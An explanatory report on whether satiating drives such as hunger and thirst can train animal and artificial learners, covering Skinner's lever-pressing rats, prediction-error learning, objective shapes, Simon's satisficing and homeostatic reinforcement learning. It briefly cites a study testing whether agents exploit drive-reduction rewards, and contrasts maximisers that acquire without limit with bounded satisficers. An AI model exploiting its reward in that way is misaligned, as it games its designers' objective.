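# Can drives that satiate, such as hunger and thirst, train a learning system?

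## What a training signal is, and why satiation raises a question

A training signal is any quantity that a learning rule uses to change a learner's future behaviour. Reward is one example. Food and water are rewards in that an animal tends to repeat whatever it did just before it got them. Hunger and thirst drive the animal to eat and drink, but they satiate, meaning that they weaken as it does so. If food rewards only a hungry animal, learning from food should slow down or stop when the animal is full, and a well-fed animal is full for a good part of the day. This raises the question of how much such a reward can teach an animal. The same question applies to artificial agents, which are programs that learn from numerical rewards, because researchers have built some with simulated bodies that run short of simulated food.

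### A rat, a lever and a supply of food

The classic case is a rat that presses a lever for food. In *The Behavior of Organisms*, Skinner (1938) describes putting hungry rats in a box with a lever and a food tray. Before the lever did anything, he had the dispenser drop 50 to 200 pellets into the tray, and the rats learned to go to the tray when they heard it operate, usually within ten pellets. Then he connected the lever. One unusually slow learner first pressed it after five minutes, and the pellet made no visible difference. The rat pressed again 51½ minutes later, then after another 47½ minutes, and then after another 25. After the fourth pellet, the gaps shrank to 43, 21, 28 and 10 seconds, and the rat kept up a steady rate until it began to get full. Other rats needed only one or two pellets, and the quickest were pressing at their full rate right after a single pellet.

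In a later session, a trained rat pressed the lever 124 times in an hour and a half and ate 124 pellets, about eight grams of food. It pressed fastest at the start and slowed throughout. The number of pellets eaten by time t roughly followed the curve N = Kt^0.7, where K is a constant, so the rate 80 minutes into a meal is a little over half the rate at ten minutes. Such sessions ended abruptly, before the rate had fallen to zero, and a full rat might not eat again for several hours. The lever still worked and the pellets were the same, but the rat now needed them less.

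### Reward, value and prediction error

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with learning from rewards, has exact terms for what the rat acquires. A reward is the number a learner receives at each step and learns to obtain more of over time. A policy is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each situation. As *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* sets out, the learner looks for the policy that yields the largest expected sum of future rewards,

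R(0) + γR(1) + γ²R(2) + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a pellet worth 1 now is worth 0.9 if it is one step away and about 0.35 if it is ten steps away.

The learner cannot know this sum in advance, so it keeps an estimate of it for each situation or action. That estimate is the value, V. Learning consists of correcting it, and the correction comes from the prediction error, the difference between the outcome received and the outcome expected. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* gives the usual form:

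δ = r + γV(next) − V
V ← V + αδ

Here r is the reward at this step, V(next) is the value of the situation that follows, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far one error moves the estimate.

Suppose the rat already knows that the click of the dispenser means food, and gives the click a value of 0.8. It doesn't yet expect anything from the lever, so the value of pressing is 0. It presses the lever and hears the click. The press brought no reward, but food is now on its way, so the prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0 = 0.72. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of pressing rises to 0.36. If the click keeps its value, the error on the next press is 0.36 and the value of pressing rises to 0.54. Further presses bring it closer to 0.72, where the error is zero.

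The rat learned about the lever at a step where the reward was zero. It could do so because the click had become a conditioned reinforcer, a once-neutral event that is rewarding because it predicts a reward. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* describes this as the strength of the method, since a learner can use its own estimates to go on learning when no reward arrives. The same paper reports the standard view that brief bursts of activity in midbrain dopamine neurons carry a prediction error of this kind. A reward that the learner fully expects produces no error, so it teaches the learner nothing, however hungry the learner is. The rat probably learned very little from most of those 124 pellets, since it knew about the lever before the session began.

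### Drive, setpoint and satiation

A drive measures how far the body is from the state it needs. The setpoint is the level of an internal variable, such as body water, at which its drive is zero. The body does best with a moderate amount of water, because too little is dangerous and too much can also do damage. In *Drive States*, Bhatia and Loewenstein compare this system to a thermostat, which detects the gap between the actual and chosen temperatures and turns on heating or cooling to close it.

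The thermostat is a simplification. *Re SMTM*, an online essay replying to a series of posts that explained the mind in terms of feedback loops, points to a well-studied group of hunger neurons in the hypothalamus. A hormone from the empty stomach excites them, while hormones from the full gut and from fat cells inhibit them. This is feedback, but it has no obvious single setpoint. Skinner went further, treating drive as only a convenient name for the link between what the experimenter does (feeding, fasting) and how strongly the animal then behaves. He thought a description of behaviour could do without it.

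Satiation is the fall in a reward's value as the animal meets the need behind it. It comes in degrees. When Skinner gave rats two, four or six grams of food just before a session in which the lever delivered food only every few minutes, the rats pressed more slowly the more they had eaten, and the relationship was roughly linear. When he and W. T. Heron withheld nearly all food, pressing rose for about five days on average and fell only as the rats grew too weak. Satiation can also be specific to one food. Skinner reports experiments by W. A. Bousfield in which a cat that had eaten its fill of one mixture started eating again when offered another, and sometimes did so twice, though a cat that had filled up on beef kidney and milk refused everything else.

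In the example, a pellet worth 1 to a hungry rat might be worth 0.1 to one that is nearly full. A learner that keeps only one estimate for the click expects 0.8, gets 0.1, and lowers its estimate, so by the end of every good meal it has unlearned part of what it knew. Skinner's rats did not unlearn in this way; they began each day's session at their fastest. The rat must somehow take its own hunger into account. *Re SMTM* suggests that a learner can value eating when hungry and eating when full differently because they are different events, as different as eating chocolate doughnuts and eating mud ones.

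In *Principles of Behavior* (1943), the psychologist Clark Hull claimed that the reduction of a drive is what reinforces behaviour. If an animal responds to a stimulus and a need then diminishes, the stimulus becomes more likely to evoke that response again. On this account, a rat learns to press a lever because pressing has reduced its hunger. Gondra (2006), in *El refuerzo en los Principios de conducta de Clark L. Hull*, shows that Hull wavers in the book over whether the need itself must diminish or the stimulation that accompanies it, such as hunger pangs. The difference matters because digestion takes time, so a pellet cannot correct a deficit at the moment the rat swallows it. By 1949, in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, Hull had chosen the stimulation. He also allowed that a neutral event which regularly accompanies reinforcement, such as the click of the food dispenser, becomes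 a reinforcer itself. Experimenters have since tested the claim that drive reduction reinforces behaviour, and *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* revived it as a formal definition of reward.

### Can a signal that stops teach much?

If Hull was right, food teaches a rat only while its hunger is falling, which gives the pessimist a strong argument. Skinner's rats did nearly all their eating in two to two and a half hours a day, about a tenth of the day. The rest of the time, they had either no hunger to relieve or no food to relieve it with. Animals do a great deal in that time, and people, at least, learn many things that meet no bodily need. *Re SMTM* gives the example of how to spell words. The pessimist concludes that a signal absent for most of the day can teach little, so something else must do most of the teaching.

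The optimist replies that needs return, and that each return is another chance to learn. Records that F. S. Keller sent to Skinner show that a rat with free access to food spread its day's eating over ten or twelve meals, so even an animal with plenty of food gets hungry many times a week. It may not need many chances to learn either. Some of Skinner's rats learned from one pellet, and in one thirsty rat, a small drink after a single lever press had a larger effect than any he had seen with food.

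Satiation is also useful. A rat that no longer wants food can drink, explore or rest, and an animal that never stopped drinking would harm itself. A need can affect behaviour even when it isn't active. People sometimes drink less so that they won't need a toilet later, even though their bladder isn't uncomfortable at the time.

Much of the disagreement is about how far the effect of one reward can spread. Ten meals a day can teach little if every piece of learning requires its own reward, but they may teach a lot if a meal gives value to the click, the click to the lever, and the lever to the path that leads to it. The discount factor, γ, limits this spread. With one-second steps and γ at 0.9, a pellet one minute away keeps less than a five-hundredth of its value, so a sated rat has practically no reason to prepare for its next meal. With γ at 0.9999, a meal two hours away keeps about half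 its value. The optimistic view therefore requires a learner with a high discount factor or some other way of bridging the gap between meals.

### Three things that satiation may reduce

A full rat learns less about the lever. Satiation may reduce the reward, the behaviour that produces experience, or the storage of that experience in memory. Discussions of satiation often conflate these explanations.

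The reward is the obvious candidate. Bhatia and Loewenstein cite evidence that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, one of the brain areas that process reward value, fire faster at the sight or taste of food in a hungry animal than in a sated one. This doesn't show that the same pellet also *teaches* a hungrier rat more, but Skinner inferred that it does. The starving rats got a pellet only once every four minutes, yet they pressed at very high rates for days. He thought of learned pressing as a reserve of responses that each pellet adds to, and at those rates the reserve would have run out unless each pellet was adding more than usual. His inference is reasonable, but it depends on a reserve that he never observed directly.

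Separately, satiation can reduce behaviour, and a rat that does not press a lever learns nothing about it. Skinner showed this with fifteen rats whose presses no longer produced food. On the first day he fed some of them beforehand, and they pressed less than the hungry ones. On the second day all were hungry, and the rats he had fed now pressed more than those that had been hungry throughout, after he corrected for differences in their earlier rates. They had made fewer unrewarded presses, so they still had more to unlearn. Their low rate on the first day was a poor measure of what they had learned. *Putting desire on a budget* makes the same distinction in its account of dopamine, separating learning which actions are valuable from expressing values already learned. Satiation does not always stop behaviour completely. Gondra describes a 1942 experiment by C. T. Perin in which sated rats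 went on pressing, which troubled Hull until he attributed it to other drives that were still active.

Being full could prevent an animal from storing a lasting trace of an event, even one it found rewarding. Skinner's results count mildly against this. Partly fed rats seemed to make about as many unrewarded lever presses before giving up as very hungry rats did, only more slowly, which suggests that they learned as much from each unrewarded press. Skinner held this conclusion tentatively because his experiment lacked the controls to settle it. The method also cannot test completely sated rats, because they hardly press at all.

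Skinner notes that a hungry dog readily learns to salivate at a signal for food, while a recently fed dog learns slowly or not at all. The experimenter supplies both the signal and the food, so the dog's experience depends less on its own activity, and a lack of experience is unlikely to explain the difference. Either the food is worth less to the fed dog or the dog stores the pairing less well. Teaching the same fed dog something unrelated to food would help distinguish these explanations, because poor storage should impair that learning too, but a drop in the food's value should not.

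## Saturating needs, satisficing and open-ended rewards

A recently fed dog may learn slowly because more food is worth little to it. How little depends on how the worth of something, U(x), changes with its amount, x. The graph of U(x) has different shapes for hunger, thirst, greed and ambition, but discussions of needs often don't distinguish between these shapes.

### Four shapes of objective

A saturating objective rises with an amount x until x reaches a sufficient level c, then stays flat. The simplest formula is U(x) = min(x, c).

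A setpoint objective penalizes both shortage and excess relative to a target level, s. A common formula is U(x) = −(x − s)², where x is the current level, so the penalty grows faster the further x is from s. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Roland Pihlakas proposes this squared form for the goals of artificial agents, with one weighted term for each need. Pihlakas points out that eating twice as much doesn't make up for having nothing to drink. Squaring makes the agent spread its effort across its needs. If both weights are 1, an agent that is four units short of food but has enough water gets a penalty of 16, while one that is two units short of each gets a penalty of only 8.

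An objective can have diminishing returns and still have no upper limit. For example, U(x) = log(1 + x) rises more and more slowly as x grows, but it eventually passes any value. With a linear objective, U(x) = x, the millionth unit adds as much as the first. Both objectives are open-ended, meaning that more is always better.

With c and s both set at 10, the formulas give these values:

| Shape | Formula | x = 5 | x = 10 | x = 20 | x = 1,000 |
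|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturating | min(x, 10) | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Setpoint | −(x − 10)² | −25 | 0 | −100 | −980,100 |
| Diminishing returns | log(1 + x) | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 6.9 |
| Linear | x | 5 | 10 | 20 | 1,000 |

Saturating and setpoint objectives are easy to confuse because they differ only once the learner has enough. Past that point, a learner with a saturating objective is indifferent to getting more, while one with a setpoint objective would make some effort to avoid it.

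The value of the same substance can follow any of the four shapes, depending on its use. Food on the table has a saturating value for an animal that can leave what it doesn't want. Body fat has a setpoint, since starvation and obesity are both dangerous. Food in a larder has diminishing returns, because the first week's supply matters far more than the fiftieth, though the fiftieth might still help in a very bad year. Grain has a linear value for a farmer who sells it at a fixed price.

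The value of water to a hiker saturates once the bottle holds enough for the hike. The body has a setpoint for water, so both too little and too much are harmful. Adding water to a town's reservoir has diminishing returns, because each extra month's supply protects against a rarer drought. For a company that sells water by the litre, the value is linear, since each extra litre sold brings in the same amount.

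Money is the usual example of diminishing returns, but how its value changes with the amount depends on its use. For a traveller who needs only the exact fare home and can't spend the change, the value saturates once the fare is covered. The money in a shop's till has a setpoint, because a surplus at closing time is as much a sign of a mistake as a shortage. For a trading program whose owners judge it on profit alone, the value rises linearly with the amount.

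If designers train a game-playing program on raw points, its reward rises linearly with its score, whereas training it on the logarithm of those points gives diminishing returns. For a player who needs only 1,000 points to qualify for the next round, the value of points saturates at 1,000. Blackjack has something close to a setpoint at 21, although going over is much worse than falling slightly short.

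### Satisficing is a rule for choosing

Unlike a saturating objective, satisficing is a rule for choosing: the chooser accepts the first option that is good enough and stops searching. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, developed the idea in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), where he argued against models in which people evaluate every alternative before picking one. His chooser has a threshold, called an aspiration level, and takes an option that reaches it. According to *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025), Simon thought that a player needs only a "good" move, not the "best" one. People have limited knowledge, time and capacity for calculation, so looking for the best move may take more effort than it is worth.

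An objective determines how much each outcome is worth, and a choice rule determines which option the agent takes. Either choice rule can be combined with any of the four shapes of objective.

For instance, an agent can maximise a saturating objective. Suppose a camper needs ten litres of water tomorrow and has no use for an eleventh. Each ten-litre canister has a one-in-ten chance of leaking dry overnight, independently of the others. One full canister gives a 90% chance of having enough, two give 99% and three give 99.9%. If filling canisters costs nothing, a camper who maximises the chance of having enough will fill every canister in the camp, because each one adds something. A camper who satisfices, with an aspiration level of 95%, fills two and goes to bed. They want the same bounded thing, and only one of them stops. (The difference matters for claims that bounded objectives make artificial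 agents safer.)

An agent can also satisfice over an open-ended objective. A person selling a house prefers $400,000 to $300,000, and $500,000 to either. The seller can still decide that $300,000 is good enough and accept the first offer that reaches it, even though more money would be worth having.

The two rules are hard to tell apart by watching, because a maximiser may also use a threshold. Suppose a seller receives offers one at a time, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and waiting for another costs 2. If the seller holds an offer of r, the expected gain from waiting for one more is (100 − r)²/200. This equals the cost when r is 80, so the best policy is to accept the first offer of 80 or more. A satisficer who happened to choose 80 as an aspiration level would behave identically, but would not need to know the range of offers or do the calculation.

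Simon proposed that experience, rather than such a calculation, sets a satisficer's threshold, which rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021) highlights a second adjustment in his account. An organism that finds nothing acceptable can widen its set of alternatives, and Simon expected more persistent organisms to rely more on this than on lowering their standards.

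Later writers often use "satisficing" to describe the shape of an objective. *Foraging as an evidence accumulation process* (2018) defines it as keeping food intake above a threshold instead of maximising it. In its model's utility function, extra food matters less when the environment is rich, so an animal may care more about avoiding threats than about finding a better patch. Millidge, in *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, gives wanting enough food for one's other activities as an example of a "satisficing objective". In this report's terms, these are saturating objectives, or setpoint objectives if excess does harm. They don't specify how hard the animal searches for the best way to get enough.

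### How little a hungry organism has to optimise

A year after introducing the choice rule, Simon asked how simple a creature could be and still stay alive. His paper *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956) describes a hypothetical organism that needs food, can store only a limited amount of energy and can see only a short distance. It rests when it has enough food. When it needs more, it wanders at random until it sees some and then goes straight to it.

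Simon treats its world as a maze of branching paths. Four numbers describe the problem:

- p is the fraction of branch points that have food
- d is the number of paths leading on from each branch point
- v is the number of moves ahead that the organism can see
- H is the number of moves it can make between meals without starving

After each move, dᵛ new branch points come into view. The chance that none of them has food is (1 − p) raised to the power dᵛ. The organism needs v moves to reach food at the edge of its vision, so it has to spot some within H − v moves. Its chance of starving before the next meal is therefore

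Q = (1 − p)^((H − v)dᵛ)

In Simon's example, one branch point in 10,000 has food, ten paths lead from each point, and the organism can see three moves ahead and has 100 moves to spot a meal. Each move reveals 1,000 new points, and the chance that at least one has food is about 9.5%. Over 100 moves, the organism sees 100,000 points, so its chance of finding no food is 0.9999^100,000, or about one in 22,000 (Simon's rounding gave one in 10,000). A blind organism would visit only 100 points in that time and have about a 1% chance of a meal.

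Small improvements in the organism's body greatly reduce its chance of starving. With a third more searching time, 133 moves instead of 100, the chance falls to about one in 600,000. If the organism could see four moves ahead instead of three, the chance would be about one in 10⁴³. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer version of the model, also shows that vision and direct movement are important where resources are rare.

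Such an organism does not compare routes and plans only as far as it can see. On average it needs ten or eleven moves to spot food and at most three more to reach it, out of a possible 103. That leaves time to look for water or anything else it needs. Simon concluded that it needs neither a utility function nor a way to calculate how much water is worth how much food. It can attend to whatever is running low. In his autobiography, *Models of My Life*, he describes the model as a workable design for a creature that must meet many needs without superhuman powers of calculation.

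The result depends on food being fairly plentiful. If food is ten times rarer, at one point in 100,000, the organism has more than a one-in-three chance of starving before each meal. Even at the original density, where the risk is one in 22,000 per meal, an organism that eats twice a day has less than a 40% chance of surviving 30 years. A larger store of energy or slightly better eyesight would solve this, which supports Simon's view that the structure of the body and the environment can take the place of clever choice.

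The organism also doesn't learn. It can already recognise food and walk to it, and the calculation shows that in a rich enough maze it needs little else. This supports doubts about whether satiating drives can train a learner, since an animal that easily gets enough to eat has little need to learn a better way to find food. It is weaker evidence about animals in poorer environments, where random search would fail and remembering where the food was could keep an animal alive.

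Simon turned the model into a short story, "The Apple", about a man named Hugo who lives alone in a windowless castle. The doors open in one direction only, a few rooms contain a meal, and Hugo can see five or six rooms ahead through the glass. He spends about three hours a day looking for food, two eating, and ten wandering idly or daydreaming. If he comes across a dining room when he isn't hungry, he usually walks through it without eating. One day he turns away from a table with rye bread on it because he has imagined the smell of French bread. He begins to prefer some rooms to others, and his searches get longer. He needs no more food than before, but his aspiration level has risen, so fewer meals count as good enough.

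### Klopf's case for maximisers

A. Harry Klopf, working at the Air Force Cambridge Research Laboratories, proposed in *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems* (1972) that animals are "heterostats", systems that seek to maximise some internal variable. A heterostat may never reach the maximum, and the maximum itself moves as circumstances change. Klopf was responding to a tradition that held nearly the opposite view, that the goal of behaviour is homeostasis, the maintenance of a steady internal state. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had concluded that homeostasis was the goal of much, if not all, of what a normal adult does.

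The variable is the excitation that neurons receive minus the inhibition. Klopf identified excitation with pleasure and inhibition with pain, and suggested that each neuron learns much as Skinner's rats did. For up to about a second after a neuron fires, the input it receives can change its connections. If more excitation arrives, the excitatory connections that helped cause the firing get stronger, and the neuron becomes more likely to fire in response to the same input. If inhibition arrives, the inhibitory connections that were active get stronger, and the neuron becomes less likely to fire in response to that input.

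Hunger and thirst still have a place in Klopf's theory because it treats homeostasis as a subgoal, necessary but not sufficient for reaching the maximum. He proposed that the hypothalamus and limbic system send general excitation to the brain's command centre when its decisions lead towards homeostasis, and inhibition when they lead away from it. On this account, an animal eats because eating brings excitation, and it vigorously defends its internal balance even though balance isn't its ultimate goal.

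Klopf's argument for this is loose, as he partly acknowledged. He reasoned that a neuron in a brain resembles a person in a society, that people seek pleasure, and that neurons therefore do too. He then argued that anything built from heterostats, including a family or a nation, must itself be a heterostat. This doesn't follow, because traders who each maximise profit can settle on a stable price that nobody set out to maximise, and neurons that each seek excitation could produce an animal that holds steady. Klopf had better evidence from experiments on conditioning and on electrically stimulated neurons, which he thought his learning rule could explain. But these experiments bear much more on the rule for single neurons than on the goal of the whole animal.

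Klopf and Simon disagree less about food than they seem to, because Klopf's animal may maximise a total to which food contributes only until the animal is full. It would still be maximising, but part of its objective would saturate. They differ more clearly on what the animal does once its bodily needs are met. Simon's organism rests, whereas Klopf's seeks more stimulation. Because repeated stimuli lose their effect, it has to look for new ones, which is how Klopf explained curiosity.

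Klopf's idea of a maximiser had a large influence on machine learning. In the late 1970s, Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton worked on a project at the University of Massachusetts that explored his theory, which he expanded in a book, *The Hedonistic Neuron* (1982). In the preface to their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, they trace their interest in the field to this project and to the idea of a learning system that wants something and adapts its behaviour to maximise a special signal. Modern reinforcement learning kept the maximisation and mostly left out the claims about neurons. The learner maximises its expected sum of discounted rewards, but the designer can choose any reward function, including one that levels off when a simulated stomach is full.

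### Bounded today, but back tomorrow

The four graphs show a single moment, whereas a bodily need lasts a lifetime. Someone who drinks two litres of water a day wants no more than that today, but will want about 58,000 litres over 80 years. Pihlakas describes such objectives, also called rate-limited objectives, as bounded "locally in time" and possibly unbounded across time, and gives the example of a need for novelty that is satisfied for one day and returns the next.

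Total reward need not grow in the same way as total consumption. If a saturating objective gives at most 1 a day, T days can give at most T, so a longer life always allows a higher total. If a setpoint objective gives 0 on a perfect day and less on any other, the best possible total is 0 however long the learner lives. A learner with the setpoint objective needs just as much water as one with the saturating objective, but it gets no extra reward for surviving another perfect day. If its designer wants it to stay alive, they have to penalize death.

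The discount factor, γ, also limits the total. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 10,000 when γ is 0.9999.

A sated learner with a high discount factor has a reason to store things. Suppose that each day's food is worth 1 on the day the learner eats it, that food keeps indefinitely, and that there will be no other supply. A larder with enough for n days is worth

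1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)

With γ at 0.99 per day, a store of food can be worth at most 100 times as much as one day's food. Food for 69 days is worth half that maximum. Each additional day's food adds less than the one before, but it always adds something, so a strictly bounded daily need can give an animal a reason to keep storing food without limit. In practice, food rots and takes effort to store, so most animals would stop at some point. Money keeps better than food and can meet many different needs, so a person may have reason to keep earning even if all their needs are bounded.

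## How the relief of a need is turned into a reward

The designer of an artificial agent can choose any reward function, but in a rat, something internal has to determine how rewarding a food pellet is and make it less rewarding as the rat fills up. Hull proposed that relieving a drive reinforces behaviour. *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2011) turned his proposal into a formula that a modern learning rule can use.

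Treating the relief of a need as a reward joins two theories. Reinforcement learning explains how an animal learns to obtain rewards, but takes the rewards as given. Theories of homeostasis explain when an animal needs food, but assume that it already knows how to get some.

### From the state of the body to a reward

The model describes the body as a list of levels, such as blood sugar, water and temperature. Write h₁, h₂ and so on for the current levels, and s₁, s₂ and so on for their setpoints. The drive is a distance between the two lists:

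D = (|s₁ − h₁|ⁿ + |s₂ − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

D is calculated by raising the gap between each level and its setpoint to the power n, adding up the results and taking the m-th root. When n and m are both 2, D is the ordinary straight-line distance.

An action then has an outcome, such as a bite of food, which changes some of the levels. The reward is the drive before the step minus the drive after it:

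r(t) = D(t) − D(t+1)

This drive-reduction reward is positive if the body has moved closer to its setpoint and negative if it has moved further away. It goes into the prediction error like any other reward. Digestion is too slow for the brain to measure the relief directly. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, a longer 2014 paper on the model by the same two researchers, therefore assumes that the animal estimates the relief from taste.

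The learner also has to treat its internal state as part of its situation, so that pressing the lever has separate values for a hungry rat and a full one. But with ten levels of hunger and ten of thirst, each place in the rat's world becomes a hundred situations to learn about. Keramati and Gutkin concede that with many bodily variables, such learning would be practically impossible unless the learner can generalize from one situation to similar ones.

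### The condition on the exponents

The published papers give different conditions on n and m for the model to work. The 2011 paper gives m > n > 2, and the 2014 paper gives n > m > 1. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the theory by Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), gives m > n > 1, but it uses m for the power and n for the root, the reverse of the 2014 paper, so those two conditions are the same.

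For a single need with deficit x, the drive is x^(n/m). With n = 3 and m = 4, which the 2011 condition allows, the drive is x^0.75. An animal six units short would then get a reward of 0.49 for its first one-unit bite and 1 for its last, so food would be most rewarding to an animal that was nearly full. That is the opposite of what the 2011 paper goes on to claim. The 2014 condition gives the right result because it makes n/m greater than 1, so the drive gets steeper as the deficit grows.

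The root m has to be greater than 1 because needs compete. Hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and a shortage of calcium reduces an animal's appetite for phosphorus. With n = 4 and m = 2, suppose an animal is six units short of food. If it isn't thirsty, a one-unit bite reduces its drive from 36 to 25, a reward of 11. If it is also six units short of water, the same bite reduces its drive from about 50.9 to 43.8, a reward of 7.1. If it is ten units short of water, the reward is 3.2. The 2014 paper describes this effect correctly in its text but prints the inequality for it with the sign reversed. With m = 1, the needs add up, and thirst has no influence on the reward for food.

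### A meal in numbers

Suppose an animal has one need, with a setpoint of 10 and a current level of 4. Its drive is the square of the deficit, and each bite of food raises the level by one unit. The last column shows each reward's value at the start of the meal if each bite takes one step and the discount factor, γ, is 0.9.

| Bite | Level after | Drive after | Reward | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
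| 1 | 5 | 25 | 11 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 6 | 16 | 9 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 11 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |

The first six rewards add up to 36, the entire starting drive. The seventh bite takes the animal past its setpoint and gives a reward of −1. An eighth would give −3. Satiation here follows from the shape of the drive, without a separate mechanism.

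A bite of k units at a deficit of x gives a reward of x² − (x − k)², or k(2x − k). At a deficit of 6, a two-unit bite gives 20, a three-unit bite 27 and a six-unit meal 36. A larger meal overshoots, so seven units give 35 and twelve give nothing. The 2014 paper treats this rise and fall as a test of the theory, since earlier models multiplied the size of a meal by the animal's hunger and therefore predicted that reward would rise in a straight line with meal size.

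Deprivation also raises the reward. The same one-unit bite gives a reward of 11 at a deficit of 6 and 3 at a deficit of 2. Both papers cite experiments in which rats had to work harder for each new reward until they gave up. Rats kept working longer if they were hungrier or if the rewards were larger. These results support the direction of both effects, but they don't show that the drive is the square of the deficit or any other particular power of it.

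The curve also makes the animal cautious. A guaranteed meal of three units gives a reward of 27, while an even chance of six units or nothing gives 18 on average. Losses count for more than gains of the same size. At level 4, gaining a unit adds 11 and losing one takes away 13. Yoshida and colleagues compare this to human attitudes to risk, but the likeness is partial, because people often gamble to avoid a certain loss and an animal with this drive would not.

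A drive penalizes overshooting only if it counts surpluses as well as deficits. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, point out that such a drive gives a sated agent a reason to return to the edge of hunger, which seems wrong for many needs. They also consider a drive that counts only deficits. With that drive, the seventh bite would give a reward of 0 instead of −1, and the setpoint objective would become a saturating one.

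With γ at 0.9, the six bites are worth about 31 at the start of the meal, while a single six-unit meal is worth the full 36. An animal that maximizes its discounted reward will therefore repair a deficit as quickly as it can. It will also take good outcomes before bad ones. Suppose that at level 4 it must gain three units and lose three, in either order. Gaining first is worth 27 − 0.9 × 27 = 2.7, while losing first is worth −45 + 0.9 × 45 = −4.5, even though the animal ends at level 4 either way.

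### A ceiling on total reward

When the rewards from successive steps are added together without discounting, nearly everything cancels:

[D(0) − D(1)] + [D(1) − D(2)] + … + [D(T−1) − D(T)] = D(0) − D(T)

In this telescoping sum, every value of the drive between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel. The total is the first value, D(0), minus the last. Since the drive can't be less than zero, the total can't be more than D(0).

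*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), which tests whether agents exploit this kind of reward, proves that the ceiling also holds with discounting, for any policy and any number of steps. Its agents have three needs that each start at 0.5, and their drive is the sum of the squares of those needs, so it starts at 0.75. An agent therefore can't collect more than 0.75 from satisfying its needs, however it behaves.

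The ceiling applies to total reward over a whole lifetime. The animal in the table gets a reward of 36 from its first meal. It loses 36 by the time it is six units short again, and its next meal only restores that loss. After ten thousand meals, its undiscounted total is still at most 36.

An animal can keep learning from a bounded need because it learns from the prediction error at each step. The ceiling doesn't limit the individual rewards and punishments, only their sum. Over a thousand cycles of hunger and eating, the animal receives 36,000 in relief and 36,000 in punishment, and it can learn from any part of either that it didn't expect.

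### Seeking reward and keeping stable

The central result of Keramati and Gutkin's theory is that if an animal discounts the future, maximizing its drive-reduction reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the setpoint. A technique for training artificial agents provides a short way to see why.

In reward shaping, a designer adds extra rewards as hints to help an agent learn. Hints can backfire by making some unwanted behaviour more rewarding than the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a kind of hint that never does so. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and for each move from s to a new state s′, add

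F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

These hints lower the agent's expected total from s by the same amount, Φ(s), whatever it does, so the best action stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that only this kind of added reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged when the designer knows nothing more about the task.

Now let the potential be the drive with a minus sign, so that hungrier states have lower potentials. The shaping term is then D(t) − γD(t+1), and the drive-reduction reward splits into two parts:

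D(t) − D(t+1) = [D(t) − γD(t+1)] − (1 − γ)D(t+1)

For the first bite in the table, this is 11 = 13.5 − 2.5. The part in brackets is pure shaping and has no effect on which policy is best. What remains is a charge of (1 − γ) times the drive after each step. The agent is in effect minimizing its discounted drive, and its total reward is

D(0) − (1 − γ)[D(1) + γD(2) + γ²D(3) + …]

For the six bites, the sum in brackets is about 50.3, so the total is 36 − 0.1 × 50.3, or about 31, as found earlier. The 2014 paper derives the same equation by direct algebra for paths that end at the setpoint. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) derives a version for agents that act continuously instead of in steps.

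If the penalty for drive alone determines the best policy, a designer could drop the shaping part and use only that penalty. With the scaling above, the six bites would then bring −2.5, −1.6, −0.9, −0.4, −0.1 and 0, and each step without food would bring −3.6. The best policy would be the same, but every bite except the last would be punished, and the learner would have to discover that not eating is punished more. The drive-reduction reward is positive from the first bite. This may be why rewards based on the difference in drive worked best of the definitions that Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) compared in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*.

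An agent that minimizes its drive over time can also act before it has a need. In one experiment that the 2014 paper models, rats received a distinctive cue before a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the rats received the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal, so they had evidently learned to warm themselves in advance.

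Warming up before ethanol cools the body can reduce the total discounted drive, even though warming a body already at its setpoint increases the drive at first. Suppose the ethanol will lower the temperature by four units on the second of two steps. A rat that does nothing has a drive of 0 on the first step and 16 on the second. A rat that first warms itself by two units has a drive of 4 on both steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the discounted sum is 14.4 for the first rat and 7.6 for the second.

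Under the equation, if an agent's life ends at step T, the final drive D(T) lowers its total reward by exactly as much as staying at that level forever would. An agent that dies of thirst is therefore penalized as if it had stayed thirsty forever, while one that dies in a fall with its needs met receives no penalty for dying. The reward makes an agent avoid dying of unmet needs, but not dying in other ways.

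### What is left to learn without discounting

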